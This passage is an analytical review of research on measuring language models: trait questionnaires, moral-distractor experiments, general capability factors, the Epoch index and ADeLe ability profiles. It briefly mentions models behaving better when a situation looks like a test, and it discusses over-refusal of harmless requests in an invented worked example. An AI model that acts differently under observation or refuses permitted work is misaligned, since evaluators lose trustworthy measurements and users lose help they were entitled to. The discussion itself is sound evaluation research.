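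These shifts are weak evidence of an unstable personality. The prompt told the model to "immerse yourself fully in this situation", added that the place and event might influence its answers, and showed it its earlier scores. A model that follows instructions well should answer as a recently divorced person might. An actor who did the same would not have changed personality. Yu and colleagues also reran tests whose repeated scores disagreed too much, so the steady baseline they report for neutral conditions is partly a result of those reruns.

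The published figures have a more serious problem. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b, each of the 30 effects of life events equals the corresponding effect found in earlier research on people, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the trait. For Claude's extraversion, for example, the factor is always 1.5, apart from rounding. Separate measurements of a model would not produce this pattern. The text also describes large falls in Claude's conscientiousness and agreeableness after divorce, but the detailed table shows slight rises. Until someone explains or corrects these figures, the benchmark's comparison of models with people is unreliable.

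### Moral judgement and a bad smell

Some of the best-known evidence against stable character in people comes from experiments on how details that should be irrelevant affect behaviour. These experiments have suggested that shoppers are more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and that people are less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Such findings are the basis for *situationism*, the view that traits explain much less of our behaviour than we assume. Its critics question the experiments or reply that real virtue exists but is rare.

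Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for similar effects in language models. They put a short story before a moral question. Some stories were pleasant, such as a quiet breakfast with a newspaper. Others were neutral, such as brushing out a hairdo after a party, or unpleasant, such as a foul-smelling drunk grabbing your sleeve at a station. The question began with "Later" to make clear that the story was over.

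In one test, a model had to choose between two actions, one of which broke a common moral rule. Most people would find the right choice obvious, for example when deciding whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. Each question appeared with the options in both orders. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that a model assigned to the moral option.

| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
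|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

Llama's score fell by about 30 points after an unpleasant story, but it also fell by about 20 after a neutral one. Most of the drop therefore comes from having any story in the prompt, much as nonsense passages changed models' answers to exam questions. The unpleasant content accounts for about 9 points in Llama and nearly 13 in Qwen. GPT-4.1, by far the strongest of the four models, lost about one point.

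In the earlier formula, all four models did worst after unpleasant stories, which is an effect of the situation, *c*ₛ. Only Llama was sensitive to stories of any kind, so that sensitivity is a candidate for *g*ₚₛ, but it still has to reappear in other tests. Qwen's response to unpleasant stories differed between two tests. When Qwen judged short descriptions of everyday acts, an unpleasant story raised the probability of the verdict "It's wrong" from 12% to 33%. When it judged longer personal conflicts from an internet forum, the same kind of story lowered the probability that it blamed the writer alone from 49% to 12%. The rule "if Qwen has met something disgusting, then it judges people more harshly" fits the first result but wrongly predicts the second.

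When Shaw and colleagues let Qwen reason before answering, it sometimes considered what a person would be *likely* to do after such an experience. The question asked what "you" would do, so Qwen may partly have been predicting how a character in the story would behave, which is one possible explanation for the stories' effect. Reasoning reduced the effect in clear-cut cases but did not remove it. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details did not reliably help, and made some of them more sensitive.

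Three of the four models are very small, and none of them could reason before answering in the tests reported in the table. The results are a good reason to test small models' moral choices with other text in the prompt, but they are weak evidence that a current leading model would abandon an accident victim because of a bad smell.

### Evidence that something is stable

Larger models may have more consistent values than these experiments suggest. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether the choices were coherent. For example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If a model's choices are coherent, researchers can assign each outcome a number, called its *utility*, so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher utility. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities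 fitted the choices of larger models better. Shaw and colleagues cite Moore and colleagues (2024), who found that models were fairly consistent across different versions of questions about values, though less so on controversial topics.

Coherence within one context suggests that a model is not answering at random, but it does not show that the model would make the same choices in another context. A model could rank outcomes in one consistent order when asked plainly and in a different, equally consistent order when told to play a ruthless businessman. Choices between described outcomes are also still answers to questions, and the experiments of Han and colleagues are a reason to check what the model does when it can act on those choices.

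Another approach is to look for traits inside the model. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, examined the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each Big Five trait, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions to shared situations, one typical of people high in the trait and one typical of people low in it. They kept features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction than for the other, then tested the effect of strengthening a feature or pushing it the opposite way.

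The features Zhang and colleagues selected still distinguished the two kinds of reaction after thorough rewording, so the features do not depend on particular words. The researchers then gave the model a separate set of realistic situations in which it had to advise a user. The table shows the percentage of valid answers in which the model chose an option typical of people high in the trait.

| Trait | Pushed down | Unchanged | Pushed up |
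|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 62.8 | 70.5 | 78.5 |
| Conscientiousness | 82.9 | 87.0 | 90.4 |
| Extraversion | 39.7 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| Neuroticism | 10.2 | 21.2 | 44.1 |
| Openness | 51.6 | 52.1 | 54.4 |

A single internal feature can therefore influence choices across a wide range of situations, at least for extraversion and neuroticism. Changing such features also affected performance on a second benchmark, which tests social skills. Strengthening the agreeableness feature, for example, improved performance at managing anger but worsened it on several tasks that call for self-assertion, a trade-off that personality researchers also see in people. The questionnaire studies offer no comparable evidence of a cause inside a model.

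Zhang and colleagues measured what happens when someone pushes a feature, which does not show that the untouched model has a stable trait. A stable trait would require the feature to stay at a similar level by itself when the situation changes. The table also contains only averages over situations, so a push might have a strong effect in some and none in others. The effect on openness was tiny, and all the results come from one small model.

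### What a trait word is worth

Trait words are not equally useful as records, predictions and descriptions. "This model scored 3.9 for agreeableness" is an acceptable record if the questionnaire, language and prompt are reported with it. The word "agreeable" alone is a poor record because it doesn't show which statements the questionnaire used, and Meyer and colleagues found that they could give a model a different profile by choosing different statements.

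How well a trait word predicts a model's behaviour depends on where the word came from. If it came from a questionnaire, there is little reason to expect it to predict behaviour, except perhaps in some of the largest models. If it came from watching the model act, Epstein's argument about averages applies. Suppose a developer samples several thousand real conversations and finds that the model gives in to mistaken users in 8% of the conversations where it could. That average should predict the rate in the next few thousand conversations of the same kind fairly well, provided that the model, its instructions and its users stay the same. It will not predict which conversations go wrong, or the rate among more insistent users.

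The case for using trait words as descriptions is weakest. Work on internal features suggests that a model could contain lasting causes of honest or agreeable behaviour, but none of these studies has shown a trait that predicts an unmodified model's behaviour across a wide range of situations. The most one can say is that stability seems to increase with capability: GPT-4.1 barely reacted to the unpleasant stories, proprietary models had less response bias, and the largest Qwen model's behaviour matched its answers most closely. But Shaw and colleagues found that larger models were sometimes more sensitive to the stories than smaller ones in the same family.

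An if-then signature is a weaker claim than a stable trait and is easier to check. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), who work at an AI company, argue in *Machine Psychometrics* for profiles instead of rankings. They define sycophancy as a tendency that appears "under specifiable conditions". The next step is to specify those conditions. A hospital would learn far more from "If the user claims to be an expert and is wrong about a medical fact, the model agrees in 30% of conversations; if the user makes no such claim, in 5%" than from "somewhat sycophantic". The fuller description would also help the developer see where to look for a remedy. The tendency to behave better under observation is also an if-then signature, with "if this looks like a test" as its condition.

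One drawback of signatures is the amount of testing they require. If the true rate in some situation is 10%, then 100 conversations give an estimate with a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and a signature with 20 situations needs 2,000 conversations. Another drawback is that some of the 20 figures will look remarkable by chance alone. The remedy, as in the summer camp study, is to measure the pattern twice, preferably with different wording the second time, and keep only what repeats.

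Deciding how broad the "if" should be is also hard. A very narrow condition, such as one exact prompt, reduces a signature to a list of past results that predicts nothing new, while a very broad one makes it a trait word again. Psychologists could start from situations that already mattered to the children, such as teasing and warnings. For language models, nobody yet knows which situations belong together, and Qwen's opposite reactions to the same kind of story show that categories borrowed from human life may group them wrongly. For now, signatures are a good way to report findings about tested situations, but using a trait word means guessing about the untested ones.

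## What speaks for a single number?

Measuring a signature takes thousands of test conversations, while a single number takes much less testing. The evidence also supports using a single number for capabilities better than it supports using trait words for behaviour. Models that do well on one capability benchmark usually do well on others, so a total can summarise many results without losing much information. Desai and colleagues saw this pattern in tests of knowledge and reasoning but not in tests of safety, so the argument for a total applies only to capabilities.

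### How a general factor works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability explained this. A *general factor* is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests. The table shows invented correlations between three benchmarks across a group of models.

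| | Mathematics | Coding | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Coding | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Reading | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 |

Suppose that each score, in standard units, is a multiple of the general factor plus something specific to that benchmark. Statisticians call these multiples *loadings*. If only the general factor links the benchmarks, the correlation between two of them is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for reading reproduce the table exactly. For mathematics and coding, for example, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor explains, which here is 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65% on average. Loadings that fit three benchmarks are easy to find, so a serious test needs more benchmarks.

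Many researchers instead use principal component analysis. Its first component is the weighted total of scores that captures the most variance, including some that is specific to single benchmarks, so the shares of variance from the two methods are not directly comparable. For the same table, the first component captures 76%.

A general factor can also appear without a general ability causing it. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, suggested that each test draws on many small, separate skills and that tests correlate because they share some of them. If two tests each draw equally on 100 independent skills and share 60, their scores will correlate at 0.6 without any general ability. Which explanation is right matters a good deal to anyone who describes a model as "generally intelligent", but little to a buyer who only wants predictions.

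### How much one factor explains

The best-known study of language models is Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023, published in a journal in 2024). One factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in scores across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the scores resemble achievement, meaning what a system has learned, more than intelligence. Ilić's first version of the study, which used different sets of models, found 85%.

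In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected published scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025. Only 19 had results on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. The first principal component captured 90% of the variance in these scores, compared with 40–60% in typical studies of people. He then analysed four of the benchmarks separately for each period.

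| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that models began to specialise when developers trained some of them to reason at length. This is plausible, but he acknowledges that four models are too few to establish it. Their scores can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component would capture at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks were unrelated.

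Not every pair of benchmarks fits the pattern either. Correlations among eight older benchmarks ranged from 0.42 to 0.96, but the correlation between MMLU-Pro, the harder exam benchmark, and HumanEval, a coding benchmark, was only 0.04.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the tendency of scores to rise together to compare models that have taken different tests. Old benchmarks become too easy and developers choose which new ones to report, so any two models may have few benchmarks in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model one ability and treats each benchmark much as an exam board treats a question, a method that psychologists call item response theory. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

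score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*ᵦ(*C*ₘ − *D*ᵦ)))

where *C*ₘ is the model's capability, *D*ᵦ is the benchmark's difficulty and *α*ᵦ is its slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73% and a model two units above it 88%. With a slope of 2, one unit is enough for 88%.

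Nobody knows these values beforehand, so software adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Suppose this gives two benchmarks slopes of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 2. Model P took only the easier benchmark and scored 73%, so its capability is 1. Model Q took only the harder one and scored 50%, so its capability is 2. The index ranks Q above P although they share no benchmark, and predicts that Q would score 88% on the easier one and P 27% on the harder one. This works only because other models have taken both benchmarks, and their scores show how much harder one is than the other.

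METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Although this measure is rather different from the index, a model's position on the index correlates closely with the logarithm of its time horizon. This agreement is encouraging, though both measures rely heavily on coding and similar technical tasks.

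Epoch AI has also looked for what a single number leaves out. In a 2026 technical note, the ADeLe Team, whose rival method is based on several abilities, reports that Epoch's Greg Burnham found two components in a set of mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. The title of his article, *Benchmark scores = general capability + claudiness*, refers to Anthropic's Claude models and suggests that they shared a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that their general capability did not explain.

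### Giving every model the same preparation

Two benchmarks may rank models differently because the models have different abilities, or because their developers prepared them differently. Two equally able students can get different marks if only one has practised on past papers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call such preparation "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It uses material similar to the test, not leaked questions, and they do not consider it malpractice. But it can make one model family look better than another that would do just as well with the same preparation.

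In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 open-weight models on 24 benchmarks that came with training questions. Before each test, they trained a copy of each model on that benchmark's training questions, tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions. They then ranked the models by their test results and compared the rankings across benchmarks.

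They measured agreement with Kendall's *τ*, the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The extra training raised the average *τ* from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that the average share of model pairs put in the same order rose from about 76% to about 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The table shows some of the averages by subject.

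| Benchmarks compared | *τ* without extra training | *τ* with extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with mathematics | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Language understanding with language understanding | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Language understanding with science | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics with medicine | 0.59 | 0.77 |

After the training, the first principal component explained 86% of the variance across all models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that one underlying factor dominates what they call a model's potential, and that much of the remaining variation in ordinary scores may come from unequal preparation.

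The researchers found that among models without instruction training, a model's accuracy at predicting text *before* the extra training also predicted its benchmark results afterwards. This suggests that the training did not simply make the models alike. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Such a wide range makes agreement easier, but it was the same in both conditions, so it does not explain the improvement. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a variant that uses reinforcement learning at test time and needs no training questions. This variant also brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks closer together.

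The result is most useful to a company that plans to train an open-weight model for its own purposes. Chatbot subscribers get the model as the developer prepared it, so the ordinary scores are more relevant to them, as Zhang and colleagues accept. The models in the study were all much smaller than current leading systems, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice.

### Ranking and measuring

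Hardt, who took part in this research, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine. One explanation for how flawed benchmarks could guide so much progress is that they are better at ranking models than at measuring them. If every model scores ten points lower on a new set of test images, the old scores were poor measures of accuracy on images in general, but developers who used them to choose the best model still chose correctly.

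Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which small changes to test data often altered the scores of older machine-learning models but mostly left their order the same. Rankings on ImageNet also carried over to other image benchmarks. Researchers had trained each of these models for the task they tested it on, much as in the train-before-test experiment.

Rankings are less dependable for language models tested off the shelf. Romanou and colleagues often saw these rankings change when the questions changed, but such a change can be trivial if it only swaps two models with nearly equal scores. Rankings are most dependable for models whose scores are far apart, but buyers are often choosing between models with similar scores.

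### A factor describes a group of models

The ADeLe Team object that the number of factors depends on which models and tests a researcher includes. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić found one, and Burnham found two. An ability that every model in a sample has, or that none has, produces no differences between them and so cannot appear as a factor. For example, if every model writes grammatical English, factor analysis will not find an ability to write grammatically, even though users would soon notice if a model lacked it.

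Correlations also depend on how much the models differ overall. In an invented example, an analyst has scores from two old models and three recent ones.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Old 2 | 30 | 28 |
| Recent 1 | 80 | 86 |
| Recent 2 | 84 | 82 |
| Recent 3 | 88 | 78 |

Across all five models, the two benchmarks correlate at 0.99. Among the three recent models the correlation is −1, so the better a model is at mathematics, the worse it is at coding. The high correlation comes from recent models beating old ones on both benchmarks, which buyers already know. Krakauer makes the same point about his own data, in which early models are bad at everything and late ones good at everything.

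A defender of the index can reply that all measurement by comparison depends on a reference group, and that an index is still useful for models and tasks like those used to build it. That seems right, but then the publisher should report how well the index predicts differences among the leading models, which a share of variance calculated from several generations does not show.

The ADeLe Team go too far, however, when they say it is inconsistent to believe both that models have one to three underlying abilities and that their abilities are jagged. *Jaggedness* is unevenness compared with the human pattern. Suppose that every model is better than people at recalling facts and worse at counting objects. Factor analysis compares models only with each other, so it leaves out this shared unevenness. A single factor could then explain nearly all the differences between models even though every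 model is jagged.

### Which tasks will a model fail?

Even when two benchmarks are strongly correlated, scores on one predict scores on the other only roughly. The average correlation among Krakauer's eight older benchmarks was 0.82. If scores on one benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, knowing a model's score on another reduces the typical prediction error from 20 points to about 11. That is accurate enough for drawing up a shortlist but a poor basis for deciding whether a model can handle a particular job.

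Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point out that two models can have the same average score even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They recommend reporting how success changes with difficulty. This would help a user who can tell how hard a task is, although tasks that are hard for people are not always hard for models.

*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) describes KAMI, a benchmark of routine office tasks such as finding words in a long text, extracting figures from spreadsheet files and querying a database. It has 19 types of question, each in 30 versions with randomly chosen details, and most models answered the whole set eight times. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, a vendor with an interest in showing that existing benchmarks mislead businesses.

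Roig compared the results with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time combined ten benchmarks. The two rankings had the same model first and the same model last. But Claude 3.5 Haiku came second to last of 24 models on the index and second on KAMI, with 75.8%. Llama 3.1 70B was also near the bottom of the index but came fourth on KAMI. Roig concludes that even an aggregate of standard benchmarks is not a useful guide to such work.

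His own tables support a milder conclusion. The rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.56, rising to about 0.86 without Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B. It would be wrong to discard those two results for being awkward, but the comparison shows that the index ranked most of the models reasonably well and two of them badly. Haiku's index score was only an estimate. A business that used the index to decide which models to test might have missed the second-best one, so it would do well to include a few lower-ranked candidates.

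KAMI also has an overall score, which hides as much as the index does. Llama 4 Maverick scored 74.6% overall, and Qwen3-14B without reasoning scored 58.7%. The results on two individual tasks look very different (the figures are successes in 240 attempts).

| Task | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| One of the spreadsheet tasks | 201 | 1 |
| One of the database tasks | 131 | 240 |

For the database task, the model with the lower total was clearly the better choice. When Roig gave one database column a more obvious name and told the models to look up the database's structure first, the average score on another question rose from 19.6 to 29.3 out of 30. The weaker models gained most, so the differences between the models almost disappeared.

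### Is intelligence a line?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the assumption that all intelligent beings fit on one scale from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A system may do well with some of the very many possible goals and environments and badly with others. To get one number, someone must sort the goals and environments into types and weight each type. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any such scheme has a rival that is about equally plausible and gives a very different result.

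Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI's strengths and weaknesses form an unexpected pattern. An image classifier may recognise thousands of objects and still mistake a slightly altered picture for something absurd. They compare this with optical illusions, which fool people but don't show that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a bizarre error does not prove that an AI system is unintelligent, nor does a high IQ score prove that it has the other abilities that go with such a score in people.

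The force of the argument depends on how strongly the abilities correlate. If they were perfectly correlated, any set of positive weights would produce the same ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this when they say that a linear scale sacrifices a lot of information *to the extent* that correlations are weak. They think the correlations are weak even among people, relying on Howard Gardner's theory of separate intelligences. This claim is doubtful, because positive correlations between human mental tests are among the most often replicated findings in psychology.

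Their argument is much stronger when applied to comparisons between different kinds of system. A correlation among language models is not evidence about whether a language model belongs above or below a person, a bat or a chess program. Someone could therefore accept the Epoch index as a ranking of language models but reject any line on it marked "human level".

### Does capability have a natural unit?

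A further objection is that even if a single number ranks models correctly, the distances between their scores may mean nothing. A rise from 20°C to 30°C is the same increase as one from 30°C to 40°C, but nobody has shown that a rise from 140 to 150 on a capability index is the same improvement as one from 150 to 160. Claims that progress is steady, accelerating or slowing depend on such distances.

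The Epoch index takes its distances between models from the S-shaped curve that its formula uses to turn capabilities into scores between 0 and 100%. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, three models that score 50%, 73% and 88% are spaced one unit apart, so progress looks steady. With another standard curve, the complementary log-log, the second gap is only about three-quarters of the first, so progress seems to slow down. The scores and the ranking are the same in both cases. Data from many benchmarks can rule out curves that fit badly, but several may fit about equally well.

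METR's time horizon is measured in natural units, but a good unit of working time is not necessarily a good unit of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to these minutes, the step between the two versions would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. A logarithmic scale avoids this odd result, but then the shape of the curve again depends on the choice of scale.

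New tests can also change an index's trend. The Epoch index began to rise faster in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. The faster rise may partly reflect the many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning that benchmark makers introduced at about the same time, because reasoning models are particularly good at them.

A buyer can still choose the higher-ranked of two models. The problem is more serious for forecasters, who could replace a general claim about capability with one about something that has its own unit, such as the cost of completing a certain kind of work or the number of errors in it.

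### Every total needs weights

Models A and B already showed that an average suits a customer only if its weights match the customer's use. The problem is worst where being good at one thing tends to go with being bad at another, as Desai and colleagues found for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In an invented example, a cautious model correctly refuses 98% of harmful requests but answers only 80% of harmless ones. A permissive model refuses 70% of harmful requests and answers 98% of harmless ones. If a share *h* of all requests is harmful, their percentages of correct responses are

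cautious: 98*h* + 80(1 − *h*) = 80 + 18*h*

permissive: 70*h* + 98(1 − *h*) = 98 − 28*h*

The two are equal when *h* is 18/46, or about 39%.

| Share of harmful requests | Cautious model | Permissive model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.0 | 84.0 |
| 39% | 87.0 | 87.1 |
| 5% | 80.9 | 96.6 |

The cautious model will rank first on a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, but a company whose users rarely ask for anything harmful will get more correct responses from the permissive one.

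Counting correct responses also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose answering a harmful request does 20 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one. If 5% of requests are harmful, the cautious model causes 0.05 × 0.02 × 20 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.21 units of damage per request, and the permissive model causes 0.05 × 0.30 × 20 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 0.32, so the cautious model is better again. The factor of 20 is a judgement about harm that cannot be derived from benchmark results.

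Real rankings depend on the mixture of users as well. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) compares rankings for particular combinations of language and task, such as creative writing in Portuguese. These rankings separated pairs of models more clearly than rankings from random subsets of the data did. A global leaderboard can therefore show two models as close when each is clearly preferable for some users. One ranking was enough under the paper's looser standards, but the stricter standards required three or more.

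A total is still useful in practice because developers cannot release a separate model for every use, as Zhang and colleagues note, and they need some way to decide whether a general-purpose model has improved. When the component scores correlate strongly, most reasonable weights will lead to the same decision. When they conflict, as with refusals, the publisher can let users enter their own share of harmful requests and how much weight they give each kind of mistake. This requires only the two rates for each model and simple arithmetic.

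## What does a profile of abilities add?

Reporting a model's rates for harmful and harmless requests separately already replaces one number with two. An *ability profile* goes further and gives a separate score for each kind of ability. Developers often publish charts of a model's accuracy in mathematics, coding and reading. These look like profiles, but accuracy also depends on how hard each test is. A model that scores 70% on logic tests and 50% on reading tests may simply have taken easier logic tests. Comparing the two scores requires a scale of difficulty that works for both kinds of test and does not shift when someone adds harder questions.

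### How ADeLe builds a profile

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is one attempt at such a scale. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced it, and *Nature* published a later version of the paper in April 2026.

Zhou and colleagues began by writing 18 rubrics for rating benchmark items. Each rubric describes levels of one demand that an item can make, from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how long it takes, both of which can make an item harder without requiring more ability. GPT-4o then used the rubrics to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

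One of these items is a medical question about a 58-year-old man. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues give it the following ratings.

| Level | Demands |
|---|---|
| 5 | Knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine |
| 4 | Knowledge of natural sciences |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, unusualness |
| 2 | Quantitative reasoning, formal-science knowledge, attention, finding relevant information, critical thinking, length |
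| 1 | Verbal expression, knowing what one does not know |
| 0 | Spatial reasoning, understanding other minds, everyday knowledge, social-science knowledge, forming new concepts |

The next step is to run a model on all the items and see how its success rate falls as the demands rise. Because nearly every item makes several demands at once, Zhou and colleagues count an item towards an ability only if no other demand has a higher level. The medical question therefore counts towards applied-science knowledge, at level 5, and towards nothing else. They then fit an S-shaped curve, of the kind the Epoch index uses, to the model's success rate at each level *d*:

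success = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*d* − *a*)))

Here *k* sets how steeply success falls, and *a* is the model's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. If *k* were 1, it would solve 79% of the items at level 3 and 33% of those at level 5.

An ability score of this kind depends less on the mixture of items than an average does. Llama correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 items used for its natural-science curve. If an evaluator included each of the 699 hardest items 500 times, the average would fall below 40%, but the success rate at each level and the ability score of 4.3 would stay the same. Unlike a general factor, the score also does not depend on other models' results.

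Different items could change the score, even though copies of the same items would not. If new level-5 science questions also required level-5 reasoning, Llama would probably fail more of them and its science score would drop. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how demands occur together in their set of items. Scores above 5 are partly guesswork. The rubrics stop at "5 or more", so the researchers assumed that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20, and when fitting the curve they gave this assumption as much weight as all the measured levels combined.

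### Predicting success on a new item

An evaluator who knows a model's abilities and an item's demands can compare them to predict the model's chance of success. Suppose a model has an ability of 2 in applied-science knowledge and 5 in logical reasoning. The medical question demands 5 in knowledge and 3 in reasoning. With *k* equal to 1, the model's chance of success is about 5% based on knowledge alone and 88% based on reasoning alone. The average of these is 46%, which seems too high, since good reasoning cannot make up for missing medical facts. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 20%.

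Zhou and colleagues tested simple formulas like this one, but a trained predictor did better. The predictor was a *random forest*, a program that combines many decision trees. Its inputs were each item's 18 demand levels and the chance of guessing the answer. They trained it on a model's results on some items, so that it learned which combinations of demands led to failure, and then used it to estimate the model's chance of success on other items.

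AUROC measures these forecasts by the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering. The table shows average AUROC over 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Information behind the forecast | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 demands and chance of guessing | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
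| Question text, read by a fine-tuned Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text, reduced to average word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One overall rating of difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The model's average accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As a predictor, average accuracy scores 0.5 because it gives every item the same chance of success. On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama model predicted as well as the random forest based on demand ratings, but it did worse on unfamiliar ones. For each model studied, training Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor, while training the random forest took four seconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the work of rating the items.

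The most informative comparison is with a single difficulty rating, for which GPT-4o judged how hard each question was from 1 to 5. The 18 demands improved on this rating by 0.11 on familiar tasks but by only about 0.05 on new benchmarks, where the single rating provides about four-fifths of the improvement over guessing. This shows that much of ADeLe's success in forecasting comes from rating difficulty at all, and less from dividing it into 18 kinds. It doesn't justify using a single benchmark score to describe a model, because the difficulty rating describes the item.

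On new benchmarks, forecasts worsened most for reasoning models. AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, an early reasoning model and the most accurate of the 15, compared with a fall from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before it answers. The fine-tuned Llama predictor did almost as well for o1, at 0.70. Zhou and colleagues think this happened mainly because their items cover too few combinations of demands, but also because they include too few very hard items for the strongest models. More varied items might help, but for now the weakness affects many current models, which also reason before they answer.

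In its summary of the work, the ADeLe Team reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure seems to be the AUROC for those models on *familiar* tasks (0.88 and 0.87). An AUROC of 0.88 means that if we pair an item the model got right with one it got wrong, the predictor gives the first a higher chance of success in 88% of such pairs. It does not mean that the predictor is right about 88% of items.

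### What the profiles showed

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Meta's Llama family and a group of small models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger reasoning model. Larger models had more knowledge. Models trained to reason at length, even small ones, did better at logic and mathematics, and also at finding relevant information and understanding other minds. A buyer could use this pattern to decide whether a cheap reasoning model is enough for a task that needs little specialised knowledge.

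The largest model in a family was little better than the second-largest in almost every ability. Benchmark averages could have been misleading here, because they flatten as they approach 100% even if ability is still rising.

The demand ratings also help show what benchmarks measure. A test from China's civil service examination is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but its items also place considerable demands on almost every other ability, so a low score might have many causes. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time contain items of such similar difficulty that they can barely distinguish between models that are all above that level, or all below it. Across all 20 benchmarks, only about 300 items tested understanding of other minds well enough to count towards that ability's curve.

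Differences in how demanding benchmarks are may explain some disputes about whether language models can reason. According to the ADeLe Team, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another because the second is much more demanding. Researchers who draw opposite conclusions from these scores may both have measured accurately.

### From jagged to a jaggedness index

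In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could manage some tasks people find hard while failing at perception, which people find easy. The word "jaggedness" for this unevenness comes from a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as finding that the tasks AI could take over were not the ones people considered easy.

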